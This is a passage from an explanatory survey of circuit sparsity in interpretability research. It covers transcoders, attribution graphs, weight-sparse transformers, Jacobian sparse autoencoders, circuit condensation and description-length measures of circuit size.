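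The effects of large weights can also cancel out. One transcoder feature detects newlines in computer code, but its largest positive weights come from positions in the text. Position also affects this feature through attention, and the two effects nearly cancel, leaving a roughly constant input. A reader who looked only at the largest direct weights would wrongly conclude that the feature tracks position. The size of a weight is therefore an unreliable guide, although the largest weights were helpful and easy to understand for another feature, which responds to Chinese text.

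Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats per token, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. But the remaining 15% is still about 50 million weights. When Turner and colleagues kept only 1%, roughly the number of parameters in the original model, performance got much worse.

They also measured helpfulness directly for a random sample of 7,765 weights. Of these, 47.6% were helpful on average, although many had tiny effects. They estimated that retaining 90% of the total helpfulness would take 2.43% of the weights, or about 8 million, and retaining 99% would take 13.6%, or about 45 million. These estimates ignore the combined effect of removing many weights together. Interference explains only part of the density, because many of the weights in this graph are useful. Turner and colleagues think that choosing different nodes is more likely to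 give a sparse graph than improving the rule for removing edges.

### Graphs for one prompt

To trace how an SAE feature before an MLP block affects one after it, a researcher has to go through the hidden units in between. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, point out that an SAE feature typically combines very many units, each with its own nonlinearity. A ReLU unit passes on changes in its input when it is active and blocks them otherwise, so the connection between two SAE features varies from prompt to prompt. Researchers originally hoped that transcoders would instead provide fixed weights that are easy to read.

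A transcoder avoids this problem by replacing the whole block. Each transcoder feature has its own read and write vectors, so the effect of feature s on a later feature t is

(activation of s) × (write vector of s · read vector of t)

The first factor depends on the prompt, while the second is fixed. Dunefsky and colleagues wanted fixed weights because tests on single prompts don't generalise. A researcher might find that a feature for Polish surnames activates some later feature, but still not know whether English surnames do the same. Fixed weights can help answer such questions. For one feature in GPT-2 small, the tokens with the largest direct weights were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", all European surname endings, mostly Polish.

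In a blind comparison, Dunefsky and colleagues also judged transcoder features to be about as interpretable as SAE features (41 of 50, compared with 38 of 50). But the fixed weights between features still contain interference, because the features write to and read from the same narrow residual stream. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) found that these weights were often harder to interpret than graphs for single prompts. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many of the weights connect features that were never active together in millions of tokens of text.

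That is why Anthropic's attribution graphs describe one prompt at a time. Ameisen and colleagues multiply each weight by the source feature's activation on the prompt and include only active features, so a large interference weight disappears if the feature at either end is inactive. They also hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values for that prompt, which makes the direct effects between features linear. As a result, the graph shows what information moved between positions but not why the attention heads moved it.

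Even a graph for one prompt is dense before pruning. About 100 features are active at each token, so a prompt of 20 tokens has about 2,000 active features and up to 2 million edges between them. Ameisen and colleagues typically prune the graph to a tenth of its nodes, which reduces the share of behaviour it explains by 20%.

A graph made this way can't answer general questions like the one about surnames. One compromise is to average effects over many prompts, so that connections between features that are rarely active together count for less. The result is more general, but it can hide a connection that is important on only a few prompts.

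### Evidence that hidden units give sparse circuits

Polysemantic neurons and dense weights both suggest that hidden units are a poor choice of node. The main evidence against this is Arora and colleagues' finding that circuits of hidden units can be about as sparse as circuits of SAE features.

They used four sets of sentences in which a model has to choose a verb that agrees with its subject. In the simplest set, "The parents" should be followed by "are" instead of "is". Another puts a phrase between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars", and the other two contain relative clauses. For each set, they used 300 pairs of sentences to rank the units and 40 others to test the resulting circuit. Their main model was Llama 3.1 8B.

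They used the same faithfulness score as Marks and colleagues. If m is the logit difference for the full model, m₀ the difference with every node at its average, and m_C the difference with only the nodes outside the circuit at their averages, then

faithfulness = (m_C − m₀) / (m − m₀)

Completeness uses the same formula but ablates the circuit and leaves everything else in place, so the ideal value is 0. Suppose the full model scores 5 and the fully ablated model scores 1. If the circuit scores 4.6 by itself, its faithfulness is 0.9. If the model scores 1.4 with the circuit ablated, completeness is 0.1, so little of the ability lies outside the circuit.

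Circuit size depended on the method used to rank units. Arora and colleagues first used integrated gradients, which moves a unit's activation in steps from its value on one prompt to its value on another and averages the gradient of the score over those steps. With this method, circuits of hidden units were far smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates but still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features.

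They then tried RelP, which needs one gradient calculation instead of ten. It treats the attention pattern, the normalisation factor and part of each unit's nonlinearity as constants. Each hidden unit in Llama reads the stream twice and multiplies the two results, so RelP has to divide the credit between them. If the results are 3 and 4, multiplying each by its gradient gives 12, for a total of 24, but their product is only 12. RelP halves the gradients to correct for this. With RelP, they found the circuit of about 200 hidden units described earlier, which closed the gap with SAEs.

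Arora and colleagues found that hidden units still gave much smaller circuits than MLP outputs when they ranked units using only the original sentences, without the versions that change the subject's number. This also held when they set ablated nodes to zero instead of to an average value. Results were similar on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, where hidden units came close to SAEs. For Gemma-2-2B, it made little difference whether the SAEs had about 16,000 or 65,000 features.

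They also found that single units could have large effects. On 50 questions about state capitals, they scaled the activation of one unit in layer 23 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct between zero and twice its normal value. This alone switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases.

This is good evidence that useful circuits don't need a learned dictionary, but weaker evidence that hidden units are easy to understand. One of the most important units for verb agreement is active in one direction for the English word "it" and in the other for various Russian nouns and pronouns. A unit in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un". Both units make some sense in context, but neither has a single clear meaning. Arora and colleagues also removed 12 units by hand from the circuits they traced for the capitals task.

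The sparsity is also mostly in the nodes, since the circuit in Arora and colleagues' edge test still had about 100,000 edges. They describe this as 10% of the candidates, but 1,000 units could have 500,000 edges, which would make it 20%, so at least one of these figures must be rough. Either way, the average unit in the circuit has on the order of 100 incoming edges.

The choice of measure also matters, because the difference between two verbs is a small part of what a language model predicts. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) searched for the subgraph of a given size that best approximates a model's full output. In a variety of models, a small subgraph, mostly of nodes in early layers, could reproduce the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. Matching the rest of the distribution is a stricter requirement, which a circuit that chooses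 the right verb may not meet.

### How dense weights produce sparse effects

The weight graph of Llama 3.1 8B is far denser than that of GPT-2 small. Llama has 32 blocks of 14,336 hidden units, which gives about 102 billion pairs of units in different blocks. Each pair has two direct weights because the later unit reads the residual stream through two sets of weights. Yet a few hundred units can control the model's choice between two verbs.

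Both can be true because the effect of an edge depends on more than its weight. Marks and colleagues estimate this effect by multiplying the weight by the change in the source unit between two prompts and by the target unit's effect on the answer, so an edge has a large effect only if all three are large enough. Suppose 1% of the units in an earlier block change noticeably between the prompts, and 1% of those in a later block matter for the answer. In GPT-2 small, that leaves about 31 sources and 31 targets, with roughly 940 edges between them instead of 9.4 million. All the other edges have nonzero weights but almost no effect on this comparison.

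Individual behaviours can have small circuits even when the decomposition of the whole network is dense, because different tasks can use different edges. Suppose we split the units in each of the two blocks into 100 equal groups, which gives 10,000 pairs of a source group and a target group. If each of 10,000 tasks used a different pair, each task's circuit would have about 940 edges, but together the tasks would use all 9.4 million.

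Ablating with averages also helps explain why so many small effects can be left out. Suppose 3,000 weak sources each contribute 0.01 to a unit on average, and each contribution varies independently by about 0.001. Their total averages 30 but varies by only about 0.001 × √3,000 ≈ 0.05. Replacing the sources with their averages loses only this variation, while replacing them with zeros also removes the 30.

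### Sparse causes and dense learners

There is a general argument that networks should be dense even if the world they model is sparse. A few causes can explain most of what we observe. For example, a handful of moving objects account for most of the changes in a video's millions of pixels. This suggests that the best model would be a sparse graph, with a node for each object and edges only between objects that interact.

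Nobody knows the right graph in advance. Gradient descent works by small adjustments, so it can't directly make the yes-or-no choice of whether to connect two nodes. Researchers usually connect everything to everything instead and let training adjust the strength of each connection. This makes the problem manageable, but few of the strengths end up at exactly zero. Graphics processors also multiply full tables of numbers very efficiently and usually gain little from zeros scattered through them, so researchers have little practical incentive to look for sparse connections.

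The world may not be completely sparse either. A few strong causes explain a large share of most data, but there is a long tail of weaker ones, and larger networks seem to keep improving partly by learning more of them. A graph that includes only the strong causes would then summarize the data well but predict it poorly. Turner and colleagues' results are consistent with this. In their work, 2.43% of the weights accounted for an estimated 90% of the total helpfulness, but reaching 99% took over five times as many.

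This argument explains why dense networks are easier to train, but it doesn't rule out a sparse description of what they learn. For example, computing the outputs 2x + y and x + 2y from x and y takes four edges. The sum of the outputs is 3(x + y) and their difference is x − y, so the same computation takes only two edges if the nodes are the sums and differences of the inputs and outputs. Changing the nodes is harder for hidden units, because the nonlinearity acts on each unit separately and a mixture of two units doesn't behave like a unit. Researchers who want different nodes have to train a replacement, such as a transcoder, and accept some error, or train the network differently from the start.

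## Methods that make the graph sparse

Researchers can get a sparse graph by training the network to have one or by training a replacement for part of the network. Leo Gao, the first author of the paper on weight-sparse transformers, distinguishes three kinds of sparsity in his post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*. Activation sparsity means that each feature is active only occasionally, circuit sparsity means that most features have no connection to most other features, and weight sparsity means that most of the weights are zero.

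A network can have activation sparsity without circuit sparsity. Suppose 1,000 features feed 1,000 later ones, and each feature is active on 1% of tokens. A typical token then activates about 10 features in each group, with at most 100 edges between them. But if every feature connects to every later one, the whole graph has a million edges. If each later feature had five inputs, the graph would have only 5,000. Standard training for SAEs and transcoders rewards activation sparsity but not circuit sparsity, so we have no reason to expect it to produce the smaller graph.

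Sparse weights make a circuit sparse if its nodes are the network's own neurons and residual channels, because each zero weight is then a missing edge. But a sparse circuit doesn't require sparse weights. Rotating the residual stream would fill in many of the zero weights, yet the features would keep the same few connections. Gao argues for weight sparsity because it guarantees sparse interactions with no interference weights, but the resulting models take a great deal of compute to train.

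### Training with almost every weight at zero

Gao and colleagues trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code. After every training step, they kept the same fraction of entries in each weight matrix, choosing the largest, and set the rest to zero. Training can therefore change which connections exist as well as how strong they are. Suppose a matrix may keep two weights, currently 0.90 and 0.03. If the next step moves a third weight from zero to 0.04, the third weight stays and the 0.03 becomes zero.

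The networks start dense, and the number of nonzero weights falls steadily over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end. Activations are also mildly sparse, with about a quarter nonzero at each point. The one component that stays dense is a table with an entry for every pair of tokens. It adjusts the output scores according to the latest token, so the sparse weights don't have to store how often one token follows another. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries, but each has a simple meaning.

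The nodes are as small as the architecture allows. A node is one neuron, one coordinate of an attention head's queries, keys or values, or one residual channel at the point where a block reads it or writes to it. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. The simplest MLP circuit has three nodes and two edges: a neuron, the one channel it reads and the one channel it writes to. A circuit's edges are the same on every prompt, so researchers don't have to choose between counting weights and measured effects.

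To compare models, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks in which the model chooses between two next tokens. In one, it should choose "in" if a loop began with "for" and a colon if it began with "while". For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that reaches a loss of 0.15 nats. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 86% would have about this loss.

The search gives every node a switch with the same setting at all positions and on all prompts. A node that is off takes its average activation over the training text. A switch is on when its learned number is positive. The jump from off to on has no useful gradient, so the method uses the slope of a smooth curve instead. The method minimises the task loss plus a penalty for each node that stays on, then adjusts the number of nodes left on until the loss reaches the target.

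At any given task loss, circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than circuits in a dense model that predicted the training text equally well. Switching off only a circuit's nodes badly damaged performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. However, a later replication has cast doubt on these pruned circuits.

Some of the 16-fold difference may come from how circuit size is measured. The method removes nodes, but size is mainly the number of edges. If 20 surviving nodes in a dense model feed 20 others, all 400 weights between them count, including any that hardly matter. In a sparse model, most of those 400 would already be zero. Pruning individual edges might therefore shrink the dense circuits more than the sparse ones, and Gao and colleagues say it would be better than pruning nodes.

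Making a model sparser gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making it wider with the same number of nonzero weights gave smaller circuits and better predictions, because each neuron then had fewer connections and training could select from more possible connections. However, it was difficult to keep circuits interpretable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights.

### The string-closing circuit

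The clearest circuit closes a Python string with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

The embedding of the opening quote token writes to different residual stream channels for single and double quotes. Two neurons in the first MLP block read these channels. One is positive for either quote, so it detects that a quote is present. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single quote, so its sign indicates the type.

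An attention head in layer 10 then uses the detector as its key and the type as its value. Its query at the last token is a positive constant, so it attends to tokens where the detector is active. Suppose the detector gives the opening quote an attention score of 10 and the 20 other tokens scores of 0. The softmax function, which turns scores into shares of attention, gives the opening quote a share of e¹⁰/(e¹⁰ + 20), or 99.9%. The head therefore writes about +1 if the type is +1, which raises the score of the double quote, and raises the score of the single quote if the type is −1.

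Gao and colleagues checked that the query acts as a constant by fixing it at one value. This raised the loss on the training text by 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ nats per token, while removing the head's contribution raised it by 1.47 × 10⁻⁴. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a summary for general readers, reports that the model fails at the task without these few edges.

The circuit is also fairly isolated. Its two neurons, its query-key channel and its value channel have 41 edges in total to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. A researcher might therefore find it by following weights, without choosing a task first. The bracket-counting circuit is less isolated. Its diagram has 4 edges, but its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network. The parts that the researchers removed or merged by hand have another 1,217.

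A third circuit tracks the type of a variable. The model should later follow "current" with ".add" if the code sets "current = set()", or with "+=" if the variable holds a string. One attention head copies the variable's name to the position of "set()". A later head uses the name to find that position and copies the type from it. This circuit uses seven attention channels with 100 edges to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues explain it only partially.

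### Size as a proxy

Gao and colleagues call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability". They chose these three circuits to study by hand because the circuits looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. In harder tasks, a concept is often spread over several nodes that also do other things.

A correct prediction about new inputs is a better sign of understanding, and the bracket circuit yielded two. Because the circuit relies on an average over the text so far, an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should make the model treat a flat list as nested, and it did. A very long list should make the average too low, since two open brackets among 40 tokens give the same average as one among 20. The full model did make mistakes on long nested lists, and so did dense models of similar ability.

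*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tries to avoid using tasks by examining whether weights can be explained individually. If they can, researchers could describe the whole network weight by weight, rather than only the behaviours they thought to test.

### The cost, and bridges to dense models

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability, partly because graphics processors gain little speed from scattered zeros. An H100 processor can do about 989 trillion operations per second on the units it uses for full matrices, but only about 60 trillion on its other units. Training also requires calculating updates for the zero weights, in case any of them should become nonzero again.

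Gao and colleagues conclude that nobody is likely to train a leading model this way. They suggest building sparse models up to about GPT-3's ability and looking for patterns that also occur in larger dense models. Barez and colleagues still list both the cost and the difficulty of scaling as open problems. Making only part of the model sparse can reduce the loss of ability. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* describes a 2026 model by Drori with a sparse core and a dense output stage, which loses less performance than a fully sparse one.

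Another approach is to connect a sparse model to an existing dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate between the two models' activations before every attention and MLP block. They trained the bridges to translate accurately. They also ran text through the first few blocks of one model, translated the activations, finished in the other model, and trained the result to stay close to the dense model's own output.

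The researchers tested the bridges on a four-layer dense model. In the sparse model, they found a channel for the type of quote and changed it from its double-quote value to its single-quote value. They then translated this change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A similar test on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These results, which the researchers describe as preliminary, suggest that the dense model represents the same information, but they don't show that it processes the information through the same circuit.

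### Looking for a sparser basis

Other methods leave the network's weights unchanged and look for new nodes with fewer connections between them. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, tried to do this without using more directions than a layer has dimensions. They dropped the directions in which a layer's activations hardly vary and rescaled the others. They then measured how each remaining direction affects the next layer, dropped those with almost no effect, and rotated the rest to make the connections as sparse as possible. This is the same idea as replacing x and y with their sum and difference in the earlier example with four edges.

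The method kept a small CIFAR-10 image classifier within 0.1 percentage points of its original accuracy with only 25 edges between each pair of layers. One direction in each layer separated animals from vehicles. When Bushnaq and colleagues set the activation along this direction to its average for the correct group, accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%, which supports their interpretation. In transformers that do modular addition, the new basis always needed fewer edges across the attention layer than a basis of principal components, but across the MLP layer it did so in only three of five models.

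The method failed on language models. In GPT-2 small, the researchers could remove 80% to 95% of the edges while raising the loss by less than 0.1, but principal components did nearly as well. With 768 directions on each side, even removing 95% would leave about 29,000 edges between two layers. A few directions clearly represented position in the text, but most were hard to interpret. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect the problem was the limit on the number of directions, because it rules out superposition.

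SAEs don't have that restriction. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, train one SAE on the input of an MLP block and another on its output, and add a penalty for connections between the two sets of features. They measure the connections with a Jacobian, a table of slopes. Its entry Jᵢⱼ is the change in output feature i for each unit of change in input feature j. For features that are active on a given token, it is

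Jᵢⱼ = sum over hidden units m of (eᵢ · wₘ) σ′(zₘ) (rₘ · dⱼ)

Here dⱼ is the direction of input feature j, and rₘ and wₘ are the read and write vectors of hidden unit m. The second SAE reads output feature i with the vector eᵢ, and σ′(zₘ) is the slope of the unit's nonlinearity at its current input. Suppose an input feature adds 1 to the input of each of two active ReLU units, and these units affect an output feature with weights 2 and −2. The entry is 2 − 2 = 0, so the features have no edge between them even though both connect to the same hidden units. On another token where only the first unit is active, the entry is 2.

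The training loss is

reconstruction error of both SAEs + (μ/k²) × sum of |Jᵢⱼ|

where μ sets the strength of the penalty and k is the number of features active at once. Adding absolute values favours a few large entries over many small ones. For example, a single slope of 1 costs 1, while four slopes of 0.5 cost 2, although the squares add up to 1 in both cases.

A full table for 32,000 input and 32,000 output features would have about a billion entries per token. But each SAE allows only k active features, usually 32, so at most 1,024 entries can be nonzero. By computing only those entries, with a formula worked out by hand, researchers can train a pair of Jacobian SAEs in only about twice the time it takes to train one ordinary SAE.

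In three Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters, the penalty greatly reduced the number of large entries. With a moderate penalty, the SAEs reconstructed activations almost as well as ordinary SAEs, and a language model could predict when their features would be active about as accurately. Stronger penalties made reconstruction worse, mainly in the output SAE.

Farnik and colleagues also tried the method on networks with random weights. The Jacobians were sparser in trained networks, and the penalty helped more there. Sparse connections therefore seem to reflect something the network learned. This evidence is useful because Heap and colleagues had earlier found that SAE features from random transformers could score about as well on automatic interpretability tests as features from trained ones.

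A slope describes only small changes, so a larger change could have a large effect even where the slope is near zero. To check, the researchers subtracted 1 from input features, whose median value was 2.5. In 97.7% of 10 million pairs, the output feature changed by almost exactly the amount the slope predicted. In most of the exceptions they examined, the subtraction had switched the output feature off.

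This still doesn't establish that the whole graph is sparse. The penalty applies to one token at a time, so an output feature could have three inputs on one token and a different three on the next. The Jacobian also has zeros for inactive output features, so it can't show which input features are keeping them inactive. The method covers one MLP block at a time, and Farnik and colleagues left properly interpreting the strongest connections for later work.

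### Features with fixed connections

*Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders*, a post about an early-stage project, describes a way to make the same few connections serve for every input. It uses cross-layer transcoders for the MLP blocks and SAEs for the attention outputs. Each virtual weight between two features gets a mask, which is 1 if the features are connected and 0 if they are not. Leaving out constants, the input to a feature is

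sum over earlier features of (mask × virtual weight × activation)

Suppose three earlier features have activations of 1, 2 and 1, with virtual weights of 2, 0.5 and −1. The full sum of activations times weights is 2 + 1 − 1 = 2. If the mask removes the middle connection, the sum is 2 − 1 = 1. Negative connections can stay in the graph, so it can show one feature suppressing another. An attribution graph that includes only active features can miss this suppression.

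Training uses an ordinary version of the calculation, in which the transcoders and SAEs take the original model's activations as input, and a sparse version, in which they receive only what earlier features supply through the masks. The loss rewards accurate reconstruction in both versions and agreement between them, and penalises every open connection. Without the ordinary version, errors in early layers would disrupt the training of later ones, and the sparse version might produce the same activations in a different way.

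The sparse version takes its attention patterns and normalisation factors from the original model, as an attribution graph does, so it is not quite standalone. Every feature also keeps a dense connection to the vectors that enter the first layer. A count of connections between features leaves out these dense connections.

On Pythia-70M, reconstruction improved as the number of connections rose. But it was poor even with all connections open, because errors built up from layer to layer and many features never became active. Some connections made sense, such as those that traced a feature for the education sections of biographies back through similar features to ones for "university" and "faculty", but others seemed unrelated.

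Feature splitting was a more basic problem. One feature, active on capitalised words after "of", had 169 incoming connections. Most came from features that seemed to detect "of" in different contexts. A single "of" feature could have replaced most of these features, so the high count came largely from the choice of nodes. The post's author doubted that the graph gave much more insight than the largest virtual weights between standard SAEs, and expected a clear benefit only when features have fewer than about 20 connections.

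Masks also take a lot of memory. A mask between two 4,096-feature dictionaries has about 17 million entries, and every pair of connected dictionaries needs its own mask.

### Cutting edges and retraining

*Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) changes the trained model so that a smaller circuit can produce the behaviour, whereas ordinary circuit searches leave the model fixed. The nodes in its graph are whole attention heads and MLP blocks, and all the heads in a layer share one input. GPT-2 small therefore has 2,041 edges, compared with 32,923 in Conmy and colleagues' graph of the same model.

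The procedure repeats four steps:

1. Estimate the importance of every remaining edge from gradients.
2. Cut the least important 30% of edges, replacing what they carry with values from an altered prompt.
3. Train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to bring the output through the remaining edges close to the original model's output.
4. Keep the cut if accuracy on the task has fallen by no more than 5 percentage points and prediction of other text is at most 5% worse. Otherwise restore the previous state and try a cut half as large.

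If every cut succeeded, 2,041 edges would fall to about 58 after ten rounds. The original weights stay frozen. The adapter learns to match the original model's probabilities rather than the right answers, because training on the right answers could teach it to solve the task in a new way through the remaining connections.

Senthil Kumar tested eight models of up to 4 billion parameters on four tasks: IOI, subject-verb agreement, repeated sequences and Python documentation. In 30 of the 32 combinations of model and task, condensation gave a smaller circuit than the strongest search of the unchanged model. The average reduction was 8.1-fold and the largest was 316-fold. Circuits for IOI and repeated sequences shrank about 18-fold on average, but those for Python documentation shrank only 2.7-fold. In the two exceptions, condensation gave circuits of 1,877 edges instead of 798 and 453 instead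 of 240.

Most of the reduction in circuit size came from retraining. Without an adapter, the same search gave circuits 7.4 times larger on average. Removing edges gradually also mattered for the smallest circuits. Those with 16 edges or fewer had a median accuracy of 96.5%, while cutting straight to the same number of edges and then retraining gave 2.6%.

#### Why small circuits are easier to test

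A computer can test every subset of a circuit with 13 edges, since there are only 2¹³ = 8,192, but a circuit with 400 edges has 2⁴⁰⁰, which is too many to test. Nineteen of the condensed circuits were small enough to check completely, and 11 of them had no smaller subset that worked. Hadad and colleagues call such circuits subset-minimal. These 11 may not be cardinally minimal, since a smaller circuit could exist elsewhere in the model. In the worst of the other eight, the procedure had kept 12 edges when 3 were enough.

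Small circuits also make it practical to test edges in pairs, since a circuit with 13 edges has only 78 pairs. Senthil Kumar removed each pair of edges in 48 circuits and compared the damage with the sum of the damage from removing each edge alone. Every circuit, including those with only three edges, had at least one pair for which the two amounts differed.

#### The original model or a changed one

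A condensed circuit describes the model with its adapter, but there is evidence that it also tells us about the original model. The circuit gave the same answer as the original on a median of 96.5% of new examples. In 10 of the 11 cases where the comparison was possible, it was also better at predicting which questions the original would get wrong than an equally small circuit taken from the original itself. The ordinary search had already ranked most of the condensed circuit's edges as important in the original.

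These results show that the outputs and routes are similar, but the computation may differ. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the condensed circuit had 24 heads, including 17 of the 26 in Wang and colleagues' circuit. A search of the unchanged model found 25 of the 26, along with 36 others. Condensation therefore removed many heads with no known role, but it also removed nine of the 26. Some of those nine are backups, which take over when the main heads fail.

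Another test changed the signal the inhibition heads are supposed to carry. The answer flipped as Wang and colleagues' account predicts in 93% of cases in the condensed circuit, but in only 64.5% in the original model. The original model has more open routes, which may partly compensate for the change. The condensed circuit is a cleaner example of the published mechanism than the model in which researchers discovered it, which makes it easier to study but a less complete account of the original.

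Another weakness of the edge count, which Senthil Kumar acknowledges, is that it excludes the adapter and everything inside the heads and MLP blocks. Retraining could make a graph smaller by moving computation from the edges into the nodes, much as merging 100 hidden units into one node made an earlier graph trivial. A three-edge circuit in a model with billions of parameters may still contain a lot of computation.

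Retraining can also make the graph sparser without anyone choosing a behaviour in advance. Senthil Kumar cites Draye and colleagues (2025), who retrained models to use sparser attention between token positions and reported circuits with up to 97 times fewer edges.

### What each method alters

| Method | What it alters | What counts as an edge | Where the sparsity applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse training | The network, during its original training | A nonzero weight | Every input |
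| Local Interaction Basis | The basis, by rotating and rescaling | An average measured influence | A whole dataset |
| Jacobian SAEs | The basis, by learning more features than dimensions | A slope between two active features | One token at a time |
| Sparsely connected transcoders | The basis, and the MLP blocks, which they replace | A virtual weight with an open mask | Every input, apart from attention patterns |
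| Circuit Condensation | The model after training, by adding an adapter | A link between heads or MLP blocks | One chosen task |

The edge counts in these studies are not comparable, because nine weights between single neurons and channels specify a calculation almost completely, while nine links between MLP blocks leave most of it unexplained. The methods also introduce error in different places. A graph of a weight-sparse network is exact before pruning, but the network exists only for research. Jacobian SAEs describe a model that people already use, but their accuracy is limited by how well their features reconstruct its activations. Condensation also starts with a model in use, but changes it slightly.

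So far, methods that change the network's weights have produced the smallest graphs. Someone investigating a particular deployed model can't replace it with a sparse one, so changing the basis is more direct. But the Local Interaction Basis stayed dense on language models, and the sparsely connected transcoders still had features with well over 100 inputs.

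## Description length as an alternative to counting

Description length is the number of bits needed to state something in an agreed language. One bit can record a yes-or-no choice, so n bits can pick out one of 2ⁿ possibilities. A circuit's nodes, edges, weights and repeated parts all take bits to write down, and these add up to a single total, so description length could measure edges between neurons and links between MLP blocks on the same scale.

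### Prices in bits

Whether the direct circuit, with 8 nodes and 16 edges, or the hub circuit, with 9 nodes and 8 edges, counted as simpler depended on λ, the number of nodes that one edge counts as. Suppose we agree on a language that uses 8 bits for each node's constant. For each edge, it uses 4 bits to name the source, 4 to name the target and 8 for the weight. The direct circuit then takes 8 × 8 + 16 × 16 = 320 bits, and the hub circuit takes 9 × 8 + 8 × 16 = 200. Choosing this language also sets λ to 2, because each edge takes 16 bits and each node takes 8.

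Bits also register patterns that a count misses. Take a table of 1,000 × 1,000 weights, of which 1,000 are nonzero. Each address in the table takes log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 19.9 bits, so listing the addresses separately takes about 19,900. But a list also has an order, which tells us nothing about the network. If we number every possible set of 1,000 weights and state only the number of the right set, we need

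log₂(number of ways to choose 1,000 weights from 1,000,000) ≈ 11,400 bits

Listing the positions of the 1,000 nonzero weights takes about 11,400 bits, and their values, at 8 bits each, take another 8,000. The total is about 19,400 bits, compared with 8 million for the full table. If the nonzero weights all lie on the table's diagonal, a short phrase gives their positions, so the description is shorter even though the edge count is still 1,000.

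Description length accounts for reuse in the same way. Suppose a part takes 500 bits to define, and saying where it attaches to the rest of the network takes 20. Ten separate copies take 10 × 520 = 5,200 bits. If we define the part once and give it a 10-bit name, ten uses take 500 + 10 × 30 = 800 bits. If the part is used only once, the name adds 10 bits, for a total of 530 instead of 520. If it is used twice, sharing saves bits only when the definition is longer than 20 bits. This gives a rule for when to extract a shared part, which the edge count could give only for linear nodes.

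The minimum description length principle, an old idea in statistics, is to prefer the shortest adequate description. To apply it to a circuit, researchers must first decide what to describe.

### The network, or the network with its data

Lee Sharkey, first author of the *Open Problems* survey, based the research agenda in *Sparsify* (2024) on the trade-off between a description's accuracy and its length. Listing every weight in a network describes it accurately, but the list is too long to be a satisfying explanation. Sharkey wanted descriptions that lose less accuracy for a given length. He saw an SAE's training loss as a way to get them, with the reconstruction error representing accuracy and the sparsity penalty representing length.

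In the comments, a critic whom Sharkey addresses as Erik doubted that SAEs shorten the description of a network. They make fewer features active at once, but they need more features in total and lose some accuracy. The shortest program that matches a network's performance probably looks nothing like a neural network, and he saw no reason to expect SAEs to get us closer to it. If some loss of accuracy is acceptable, one could train a smaller network instead. He granted that an SAE might shorten the description of what happens on a single input. But a large enough dictionary would need only one active feature per input, and that clearly wouldn't help.

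Sharkey replied that we should compress the network together with its dataset. A network with superposition can do different computations depending on which features are present, so we can't tell what it does from its weights alone. On this view, the one-feature-per-input dictionary fails because it needs a new entry for every new input, so the description grows as fast as the data. A better description reuses parts that recur. When a new input combines circuits already described, we only have to state the combination. This also answers the point about smaller networks, because a smaller network that performs as well does much the same things on the same data, so its description is hardly shorter.

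Another commenter objected that the pair isn't much larger than the network, since developers might train on only about 20 tokens per weight. But Sharkey was multiplying the number of tokens by the number of weights, not adding them, because every input passes through the weights. A network with a million weights and 20 million training tokens has up to 20 trillion interactions between a token and a weight, and most of the possible compression is in those interactions.

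Erik answered that this account relied mostly on three undefined words, "parts", "active" and "compress", and he tried to define them. If any computer program counts as a description, SAEs are unlikely to compete with the shortest programs. Another option is to count the edges in arithmetic circuits (graphs of additions and multiplications) that approximate the network on the dataset. He thought this was his best attempt, and it might favour SAEs if the connections between features are sparse, but he wasn't sure SAEs would beat even the original network. The proposal also brings back the edge count and the problems caused by dense connections between features. Sharkey agreed that a more formal definition would be good but said he was not well placed to supply it.

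A third suggestion in the thread was to treat a formal proof about the network's behaviour as an explanation and measure the proof's length. Suppose a network has to name the larger of two numbers between 0 and 63. Running all 4,096 pairs through the network is a valid proof, but it requires no understanding of how the network works. If the network works by attending to the larger number and copying it, a proof might check that attention rises from each number to the next, which takes 63 steps, and that the network copies each of the 64 numbers correctly. Knowing the mechanism cuts 4,096 checks to 127. The commenter was already writing up results, and Gross, Agrawal and colleagues published *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* later in 2024. The advantage of a proof over the other candidates is that a wrong explanation can't pass. However, the proof must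 bound the effect of everything it leaves out, and a large network has many small effects to bound.

A more basic doubt was that a full explanation may not be much shorter than the network, however we measure it. By this argument, a model that fills 10 terabytes needs an explanation of about 10 terabytes, or some 10 million copies of *Moby-Dick*. Human concepts might shorten it a hundredfold, to 100,000 copies. Sharkey thought the estimate was reasonable, but he expected AI systems to do much of the reading and thought that many uses need only a fraction of the explanation. Finding the circuits for deception, for instance, might mean explaining 0.0001% of the network.

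### Scoring sparse autoencoders in bits

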